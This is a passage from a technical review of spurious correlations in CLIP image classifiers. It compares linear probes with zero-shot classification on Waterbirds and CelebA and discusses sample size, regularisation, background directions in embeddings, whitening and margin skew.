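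Dai and Joshi's balanced ResNet-50 probes nevertheless did much better on the worst group than their plain ones. If Dai and Joshi followed the usual procedure, the balanced CelebA probe gained 51 points with less than 1% as many images as the plain one. Izmailov and colleagues describe the usual procedure as averaging ten probes fitted to different balanced samples, which reduces the effect of any one sample's noise. But averaging could not remove a preference for the background that all ten probes shared.

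The 2020 paper likewise found that large models did well on the worst group after the researchers discarded images from the common groups until all groups were the same size, even though giving the rare groups more weight had failed. According to its theory, memorisation does harm because the exceptions are few compared with the typical images. In a balanced sample, the background matches the label only half the time, so a classifier that relied on it would have to memorise half the images.

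### What happens as the training set shrinks

Shrinking a training set while keeping its group proportions fixed leaves the log-odds unchanged. If worst-group accuracy then falls, the cause must be the smaller sample rather than imbalance.

Zhang and Ré ran this kind of experiment on Waterbirds, but not with a plain probe. They compared their contrastive adapter with Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), a method that guesses group labels and then trains a full ResNet-50 from ImageNet weights with group DRO. With 100 training images, including just one from the smallest group, SSA scored 17.6 points below CLIP's zero-shot worst-group accuracy and the adapter scored 20.8 points above it. (These figures imply a gap of 38.4 points between the methods, but the same passage gives 42.6.)

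The adapter has 263,424 trainable weights, thousands for each of the 100 images, so having enough weights to memorise the data doesn't always cause a drop. Zhang and Ré suggest that a small network on fixed embeddings generalises from fewer examples because its output changes less sharply with its input. Unlike a plain probe, the adapter also uses text prompts, and its training emphasises images that zero-shot classification is likely to get wrong.

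Dehdashtian and colleagues varied the amount of training data for their debiasing method, FairerCLIP. With a quarter of the CelebA data, which would include about 350 blond men, worst-group accuracy fell by 2.9%. With half of the Waterbirds data, or about 28 waterbirds on land, it fell by less than 6%. The results suggest that CelebA has more images than needed, as the dimension count implies, although a probe may respond differently to having less data than a debiasing method does.

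Radford and colleagues used plain CLIP probes in their few-shot experiments, but they measured average accuracy. Probes trained on one or two images per class did worse on average than zero-shot classification, even though each class had the same number of images, so a small sample can put a probe below zero-shot without any class imbalance. Radford and colleagues also estimated how many images per class a probe needs to match zero-shot classification. The median across datasets was 5.4 and the mean was 20.8, and one dataset needed 184.

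We can't tell from these numbers how many waterbirds on land a probe needs, because a few-shot benchmark has no deliberately misleading background. Nobody seems to have published the corresponding curve for worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, one could train plain probes on random subsets of 2,000 and 20,000 portraits, with the original group proportions, and on all 162,770. If accuracy on blond men were similar at 20,000 and 162,770, overfitting could not explain the low score on the full dataset.

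### Regularisation strength

A penalty on large weights is the usual remedy for overfitting, since it makes individual images harder to memorise. In the 2020 paper's experiments, a stronger penalty improved worst-group accuracy when the rare groups had extra weight, but not under plain training. Izmailov and colleagues saw a similar sign of overfitting in reweighted networks, whose worst-group accuracy declined during training on several datasets unless they stopped early. They found that plain training didn't need strong regularisation to learn good features.

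A penalty can even increase reliance on a spurious attribute. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed linear regression with a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weight vector. To measure reliance on the background, they replace the main object in an image with an unrelated one and check whether the model's output still follows the original label. With more images than dimensions and no penalty, this reliance is zero on average, because the core features determine the label up to random noise. Adding a penalty favours spreading weight across correlated features. If two features are always equal, a weight of 0.5 on each gives the same score as a weight of 1 on either alone, with half the squared length.

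Under certain conditions on the data, they prove that the penalty λ with the lowest average test loss lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature still rises with λ. Tuning for average performance can therefore make the problem worse. At very high λ, their measure of this reliance falls towards zero, but only because all the outputs shrink, which would not help a classifier that uses only the sign of the output.

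The zero-reliance result probably doesn't hold exactly for CLIP. It assumes that the background adds no information once the core features are known, but a CLIP embedding may capture hair colour or bird type imperfectly. If so, gender or background helps predict the label even without a penalty.

Bombari and Mondelli also show that a regression on a very large number of random features behaves on new images like an ordinary linear regression with a penalty, even with no penalty of its own. A model can therefore fit every training image exactly and still rely on the background as a penalised model would. The 2020 results for large models can also be interpreted this way, without assuming that memorisation causes the reliance.

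Published CLIP experiments provide little evidence about which effect dominates. Zhang and Ré list a weight decay of 0.00005 for every probe. With their learning rate and momentum, that setting would shrink the weights by only about 0.2% over a full Waterbirds run and 3% over a CelebA run. Short training must have constrained the Waterbirds probe far more than weight decay did.

Radford and colleagues searched a much wider range of λ, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁶, and chose the value with the best overall validation performance. Repeating that search on Waterbirds and recording training and test accuracy for each group would distinguish the two effects. If memorisation is the problem, a moderate penalty should lower training accuracy for waterbirds on land but raise test accuracy. If the penalty mainly increases reliance on the background, both accuracies should fall.

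## Testing reliance on spurious directions in the embedding as the cause

Moving a bird from a forest to a lake changes its CLIP embedding. Averaged over many birds, that change gives a spurious direction, along which images differ in background but not in class. Call it $\delta_a$, and let $\delta_y$ be the average difference between waterbirds and landbirds on the same backgrounds. If *d* is the difference between a classifier's two weight vectors, its reliance on the background is

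$$r(d)=\frac{d^{\top}\delta_a}{d^{\top}\delta_y}$$

The ratio *r* is how far the score moves when the background changes, divided by how far it moves when the bird changes. When *r* is 0, the background has no average effect. When *r* is above 1, the average waterbird on land scores lower than the average landbird on water.

Saying that a probe uses a spurious direction means only that its *r* is above zero. For this to explain why the probe does worse than zero-shot classification, its *r* must also be larger than the zero-shot classifier's. Most of the published evidence concerns whether the probe's *r* is above zero.

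Treating the background as a direction makes sense only if the bird and the background contribute roughly additively to the embedding. Zaazou and Thomas tested this on 300,000 composites of an object and a scene by comparing each composite's embedding with the sum of the embeddings of its two parts. The average cosine similarity was 0.79 to 0.82 for CLIP and about 0.9 for SigLIP 2, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for networks trained on ImageNet labels. Some of that similarity must come from the component that all CLIP image embeddings share, so the scores probably overstate how additive the embeddings are.

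### Erasing and subtracting the background

Dai and Joshi ran the most direct test on CLIP by erasing the backgrounds with the bird outlines supplied with Waterbirds. The probe's worst-group accuracy rose from 72.3% to 91.1% with the ViT and from 61.4% to 87.2% with ResNet-50, while average accuracy hardly changed. Both worst-group accuracies are 5 to 7 points above those of the group-balanced probes on the original images, so the background probably causes some of the balanced probes' errors too.

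They don't state whether they refitted the probe on the erased images. If they kept the original probe, it could already recognise the birds, but the backgrounds were overriding that information. If they refitted it, the result shows only that a probe does well when there is no background to learn from.

Their second test is clearer on this point because it applies a trained probe to altered embeddings. They embedded a background image by itself, giving a vector *b*, and removed the part of each bird image's embedding that points along *b*:

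$$u' = u-\frac{b^{\top}u}{b^{\top}b}\,b$$

They did the same for zero-shot classification. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Change to the image | Zero-shot, ViT | Probe, ViT | Zero-shot, ResNet-50 | Probe, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 72.3 | 36.1 | 61.4 |
| Random scene subtracted | 42.7 | 70.1 | 48.3 | 61.8 |
| Its own background subtracted | 55.5 | 88.2 | 75.2 | 79.3 |

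Subtracting the true background raises the probe's accuracy by 16 to 18 points, while subtracting a random scene barely changes it, so the probe does use the background. But zero-shot classification gains more than the probe, 20 points with the ViT and 39 with ResNet-50.

Some of the zero-shot gain does not depend on which background is removed, since removing a random scene's direction already adds 7 to 12 points. Any scene's embedding includes the shared component, and removing that component moves the boundary. Compared with removing a random scene's direction, removing the true background's direction adds 13 points for zero-shot classification and 18 for the probe with the ViT, and 27 and 17 points with ResNet-50, so neither classifier consistently gains more.

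These gains are only a rough guide to *r*, because a shift in scores changes more predictions when many images lie near the boundary. Both probes also beat zero-shot classification before the intervention, so there was no drop to explain. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on a ResNet-50 probe that scores below zero-shot on Waterbirds.

Dai and Joshi also plot zero-shot results for three encoders. Erasing the backgrounds raised accuracy on both groups with mismatched backgrounds and lowered it on waterbirds on water, so the water had been helping CLIP recognise them.

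### Subtracting gender on CelebA

A portrait has no background image that isolates gender, so Dai and Joshi subtracted the embeddings of bald celebrities instead. On this benchmark, the probe does fall below most zero-shot classifiers. Each cell gives the probe's worst-group accuracy, then its average accuracy, in per cent.

| Embedding subtracted | ViT | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 / 94.8 | 38.9 / 95.3 |
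| A meaningless string of characters | 61.7 / 94.0 | 50.6 / 95.0 |
| A photograph from Waterbirds | 58.9 / 93.8 | 55.6 / 94.4 |
| A bald celebrity of the other gender | 66.7 / 85.5 | 66.1 / 88.0 |
| A bald celebrity of the same gender | 83.9 / 87.6 | 83.3 / 87.8 |

The gain of 37 to 44 points in the last row doesn't prove that gender caused the failure, because subtracting a meaningless string also adds 12 to 14 points, and subtracting a photograph of a bird adds 12 to 17. As with the random scenes, a likely reason is that the subtraction moves the boundary, here towards "blond". Bald people aren't blond either, so subtracting their embeddings should move it further, which fits the fall of about 7 points in average accuracy.

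The last two rows both subtract a bald celebrity and differ only in gender, so comparing them removes most of this problem. With each encoder, matching the gender gives 31 more correct answers on the 180 blond men in the test set, a difference of 17 points, or about four standard errors if the errors are independent. So the probe does use gender to classify hair colour, though gender accounts for only part of the improvement.

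For zero-shot classification, the evidence on gender is indirect. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits the embeddings of CLIP's ViT-B/32 into 50 directions, rotated so that each image has large values on only a few of them, and uses text descriptions to pick out the directions for spurious concepts. Rebuilding the Waterbirds embeddings from all 50 directions barely changed zero-shot worst-group accuracy, from 38.1% to 39.0%. Leaving out the background directions raised it to 60.7%. On CelebA, leaving out the directions for the spurious concept changed it only from 74.9% to 75.1%.

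Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) likewise left CelebA out of their tests in *Debiasing CLIP* because they found no significant gender bias in zero-shot CLIP on that dataset. These results suggest that the probe relies on gender more than zero-shot classification does, but they can't establish it, because a badly placed decision boundary can keep worst-group accuracy low even if a classifier doesn't use gender.

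### Training an encoder to ignore backgrounds

Zaazou and Thomas changed the encoder instead of the images. They pasted each cut-out object onto many random scenes and averaged the original encoder's embeddings, which largely cancelled the effects of the different scenes. They then trained the encoder to give the object nearly that average embedding on any background. Finally, they froze the encoder and fitted an ordinary probe to the same biased training sets as before.

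The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent before and after this training.

| Benchmark | Encoder | Zero-shot | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 95% | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 51.3 → 72.1 | 61.6 → 92.1 |
| Waterbirds, 100% | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 51.3 → 72.1 | 24.5 → 91.8 |
| Waterbirds, 100% | SigLIP 2 | 50.9 → 59.1 | 21.9 → 92.7 |
| COCO gender, 95% | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.3 → 57.1 | 23.4 → 75.7 |
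| COCO gender, 95% | SigLIP 2 | 64.2 → 71.8 | 32.3 → 75.8 |
| COCO gender, 100% | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.3 → 57.1 | 5.3 → 74.7 |

In the last five rows, the probe does worse than zero-shot classification before most of the background information is removed from the embedding, and better afterward. The training labels and group counts stay the same, so group imbalance can't cause the initial deficit by itself. Imbalance harms the probe through the background information, and with most of that information gone, even a training set without counterexamples yields a good probe. This is the best evidence that spurious directions explain why a probe can do worse than zero-shot classification.

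The new training may also have improved how the encoder represents birds and people, so the intervention doesn't fully isolate the effect of spurious directions. As a control, Zaazou and Thomas trained the encoder to classify the same composites by their true labels. A probe on that encoder scored 71.4% on Waterbirds at 100%, well above the original 24.5%, so ordinary training on random backgrounds achieves much of the gain. The zero-shot gains may also be too small, because the image encoder changed while the text encoder that supplies the class weights presumably did not.

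The method also raised worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points on real photographs of animals, so the benefit isn't limited to pasted images. Zaazou and Thomas note that it can't be used for CelebA, where no mask separates gender from the person.

### Background cues that zero-shot classification inherits

Zero-shot classification gets its background cues from pre-training. Ducks presumably appeared more often with water than with bamboo in CLIP's training pairs of images and text. Dai and Joshi found traces of such pairings in the text embeddings. The prompt "a photo of a camel" was more similar to pictures of deserts without camels than to pictures of pastures without cows, and the prompt for a cow showed the reverse. A direction defined by class prompts can therefore include background that the prompts don't mention.

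In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured the consequences on real photographs. They sorted pictures of 45 kinds of animal by background and compared zero-shot accuracy on an easy background and a hard one. One CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. All 21 CLIP models they list were less accurate on the hard backgrounds, including OpenAI's ViT-L/14, whose accuracy fell from 85.4% to 70.3%.

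They chose the animals and backgrounds because one CLIP model did worse on them, so that model's drops are partly a result of the selection. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, also dispute that the drops measure reliance on background. They hid groups of image patches from CLIP's ViT-B/16 and recorded which groups, when hidden, lowered the similarity to the predicted class. By this measure, the background caused only 6.7% of the errors on those animal photographs, with a similar share for easy and hard backgrounds. Confusion between similar species accounted for 60.4%.

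But the two kinds of error can overlap. The model may mistake an animal for a similar species because the background suits that species better, even if the most important patches are on the animal. When Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to give objects from 33 ImageNet classes new backgrounds, zero-shot accuracy fell by 24 points on average, with drops ranging from almost nothing in some classes to more than 50 points in others. Editing may have damaged some of the objects, but the result strongly suggests that background has more than a negligible effect.

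Yeo and colleagues traced this reliance to particular attention heads, the components of a Vision Transformer that combine information from different patches. The final embedding is a sum of contributions from heads and other components, so they could calculate each head's effect on the class score separately. They looked for heads that contributed more to errors on mismatched birds than to correct answers.

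They found that some heads link background to bird class, while a different head carries most of the information about the background itself. Removing the heads that link the two affected CLIP's ability to name the background much less than removing the other head did. Replacing the linking heads' outputs with their averages and strengthening the heads that encode bird features raised zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 44.5% to 74.6% with ViT-L/14, and by 21 to 24 points with two other encoders.

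They also trained a small non-linear classifier on each frozen encoder's embeddings, using plain average loss. With ViT-B/16, its worst-group accuracy was 35.2%, against 49.7% for zero-shot classification, a drop of about five standard errors. It beat zero-shot with both larger encoders. They applied the correction to classifiers trained with JTT, which gives extra weight to images an earlier model got wrong, and worst-group accuracy rose by 3 to 14 points. They don't report applying it to the classifier trained with average loss, so that classifier's drop with ViT-B/16 can't be attributed to these heads.

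### Why high-variance directions are cheap

The evidence so far shows that both classifiers use the background. We might expect a probe to use it more, because Holstege and colleagues show that training favours directions along which the embeddings vary a lot. Their main argument concerns the maximum-margin classifier, which plain training approaches when a linear boundary separates the classes.

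Let $x_i$ be the embeddings after subtracting their mean, and let $y_i$ be +1 or −1. The maximum-margin classifier is the solution of

$$\min_w\;\lVert w\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w^{\top}x_i\ge 1\ \text{for all } i$$

The covariance matrix of the embeddings can be written as $\Sigma=U\Lambda U^{\top}$. The columns of *U* are perpendicular directions, and the diagonal entries $\lambda_k$ of $\Lambda$ are the variances along them. Assume for simplicity that none of the variances is zero. Whitening turns the data to line up with these directions and rescales each to a variance of 1:

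$$z_i=\Lambda^{-1/2}U^{\top}x_i,\qquad v=\Lambda^{1/2}U^{\top}w$$

The weights change in the opposite way, so the scores stay the same:

$$v^{\top}z_i=w^{\top}U\Lambda^{1/2}\Lambda^{-1/2}U^{\top}x_i=w^{\top}x_i$$

To rewrite the quantity being minimised, solve for the original weights, $w=U\Lambda^{-1/2}v$. Because *U* only rotates, it doesn't affect the length:

$$\lVert w\rVert^2=v^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}v=\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

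Every whitened direction has the same variance, so $v_k$ measures how much direction *k* contributes to the spread of the scores. The penalty on that contribution is divided by $\lambda_k$, so a background direction with 25 times the variance of a bird direction can make the same contribution for one twenty-fifth of the penalty.

Fitting the maximum-margin classifier to whitened data minimises $\sum_k v_k^2$ instead, which removes the advantage of high-variance directions. The same algebra applies to logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, whether or not the classes are separable. Gradient descent also learns high-variance directions first, so an under-trained probe should favour them too.

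The zero-shot classifier's weights come from text and don't depend on the variances in the benchmark's training images. The argument is therefore relevant to the second claim, because it gives a cause for relying on the background that applies to the probe but not to zero-shot classification. The argument holds only if the background direction has higher variance than the bird direction. That seems plausible for Waterbirds, where the scenery usually fills most of the picture, but none of these papers reports the two variances for CLIP.

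### What whitening changed in practice

Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on Waterbirds and CelebA by fitting logistic regressions to the features of fine-tuned networks. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on both datasets. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 13.5 points higher than with no preprocessing and 23.6 points higher than with standardisation, which rescales each coordinate but doesn't remove the correlations between coordinates.

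They weighted the two classes equally in every fit, so the gain can't come from correcting class imbalance, though the groups stayed imbalanced. Without whitening, the classifiers aligned with the highest-variance directions. After whitening, they relied on directions with much lower variance, as the derivation predicts.

Their main image results use a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and a Vision Transformer pre-trained without labels (DINO) gave similar results. They fine-tuned both networks on the benchmark before fitting the regressions. This could have increased the variance along the background direction, because the background helps predict the training labels. CLIP's frozen embedding hasn't been fine-tuned on the benchmark, so whitening might help a CLIP probe less.

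Whitening hardly changed worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, a text benchmark where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another and the spurious attribute is the presence of a negation word. The classifier
moved to lower-variance directions there too, but high variance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a direction to be spurious.

Whitening also leaves a probe free to use the background as evidence. Holstege and colleagues analyse a model in which the class and the attribute are each recorded with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With balanced classes and more noise dimensions than images, the whitened classifier's weight on the attribute, relative to its weight on the class feature, approaches

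$$\frac{\rho\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2-\rho^2}$$

The ratio does not depend on the scale of the attribute. When $\rho=0.8$, so that the attribute matches the class in 90% of images, the ratio is 0.02 for $\sigma=0.1$ and 0.59 for $\sigma=1$. If an embedding records the bird unclearly, the background still supplies useful evidence, and whitening won't stop the probe from using it.

Whitening can also inflate noise when the sample is small. If there are about as many dimensions as images, some of the estimated variances are close to zero, and whitening divides by them. Holstege and colleagues adjust the variances to limit this. The problem should be mild for CelebA but could matter on MetaShift and BAR, which have the fewest images.

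### Margins and the two skews

The argument about variance can also be put in terms of margins. An image's margin is its score for its own class, $m_i=y_iw^{\top}x_i$. The maximum-margin classifier on whitened data minimises the average of $m_i^2$ while keeping every margin at 1 or more, so it penalises scores that are higher than necessary. A classifier that uses the background has uneven margins, because the background raises the scores of typical images and lowers the scores of exceptions.

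Holstege and colleagues cite a theorem by Puli and colleagues (2023) that makes this precise for a simple model with a perfect class feature, a background feature and noise. If there are fewer dimensions than images and all the margins are equal, the classifier must use the class feature alone. The ordinary maximum-margin classifier does not penalize unequal margins, so it can give typical images very large margins.

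Even so, it's puzzling that a classifier would use the background when the class feature is perfect. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, start from a case in which it doesn't. Each image has a class feature equal to *y* and a background feature equal to +*B* or −*B*. Let *w* and *s* be the weights on the two. Typical images and exceptions then require

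$$w+Bs\ge 1,\qquad w-Bs\ge 1$$

The smallest weights that satisfy both are *w* = 1 and *s* = 0. The number of exceptions doesn't matter as long as there is at least one.

They then trained maximum-margin classifiers to separate handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with one extra input number representing the background colour. The digits alone were enough to separate the classes perfectly. Yet as the correlation between colour and class in the training data rose, accuracy fell steadily on test images where the correlation was reversed.

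They trace the failure to two kinds of skew in the training data. One, geometric skew, arises because real images in a class vary, so separating thousands of different digits by shape takes larger weights than separating a few dozen. Relying partly on colour reduces the weights needed for the many typical images and increases those needed for the exceptions, but the exceptions are few, so the total weight needed falls. Memorising the exceptions through noise dimensions reduces the weights needed in much the same way.

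Statistical skew arises because training stops after a limited time. Return to the case with two features, and let a share *p* of the images be typical. Under logistic loss, gradient descent from zero raises *s* at first, since most images reward it. It stops rising when the pull from the typical images balances that from the exceptions. Once the scores are large, that happens where

$$p\,e^{-(w+Bs)}=(1-p)\,e^{-(w-Bs)}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad Bs=\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

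For *p* = 0.95, the background contributes 1.47 to the score. *w* keeps growing, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so the background's share shrinks very slowly. The exceptions stay misclassified until *w* exceeds *Bs*. This is consistent with the suspicion that Zhang and Ré's ResNet-50 probe on Waterbirds was under-trained. Neither skew affects the zero-shot weights.

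Nagarajan and colleagues also show that, in tasks as easy as these, linear classifiers trained on data without either skew don't use the spurious feature. That result doesn't apply to CLIP because it assumes that the class feature predicts the label perfectly and is separate from the background.

### Measuring both classifiers in the same way

No published study appears to report the weight on the background direction for a probe and a zero-shot classifier on the same embeddings. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, come closest. They start a probe at the zero-shot weights, train it with a class-balanced loss, and compare the trained weights with text embeddings of concepts that don't define any class. Their score for concept *c* and class *k* is

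$$s_{k}(c)=w_k^{\top}c-\min_{k'}w_{k'}^{\top}c$$

With two classes, this is just $d^{\top}c$ for the class that the concept favours and zero for the other.

The method finds cues that change a probe's predictions. For a probe trained on CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings of ImageNet, it identified "firemen" as a cue for the class "fire truck". Păduraru and colleagues then generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl alone and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. The probe classified all the pictures of the bird alone correctly. When firemen were present, it classified only 5.3% correctly and labelled 93.4% "fire truck".

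They describe the weights as drifting during training from the class name towards spurious concepts. But "firemen" was probably already close to "fire truck" in CLIP's text embeddings, so a high score after training could come from the prompt. The change in the score between the first and last steps would show what training added.

One could compare the two classifiers directly by calculating *r* for each. On Waterbirds, this would involve pasting each test bird onto both kinds of background and averaging the differences to get $\delta_a$ and $\delta_y$. Because *r* doesn't depend on the length of the weights or the position of the boundary, it avoids the problem with the subtraction tests. If a probe starts from the zero-shot weights, calculating *r* after each epoch would show whether training increases its reliance on the background.

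Published accuracies allow a rough estimate of *r*. If scores within each group are normally distributed with the same spread, Yang and colleagues' zero-shot accuracies for the four Waterbirds groups with ViT-L/14@336px imply an *r* of about 0.5. For the probe on the same encoder, Dai and Joshi give only the worst-group and average accuracy. If the background also shifts both classes' scores equally, those two figures fit any *r* up to about 0.6. The probe may therefore rely on the background much less than zero-shot classification does, or slightly more.

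For CelebA, the simple model based on the training odds implies an *r* of about 0.44 for the probe, with gender as the attribute. The weak effect of removing spurious concepts suggests a lower value for zero-shot classification. Measuring *r* is harder than on Waterbirds because the same person can't be photographed as both a man and a woman. The measurement would have to use average differences between men and women with the same hair colour, which would include differences in hair length and make-up.

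A second test would remove the direction from both classifiers, replacing *d* with

$$d'=d-\frac{\delta_a^{\top}d}{\delta_a^{\top}\delta_a}\,\delta_a$$

and then choosing each boundary again on validation images. If reliance on this direction causes the probe's drop, most of the gap to zero-shot classification should close. A gap that remained could come from other background directions, since an ocean and a lake, or bamboo and broadleaf forest, may differ in ways that one average misses.
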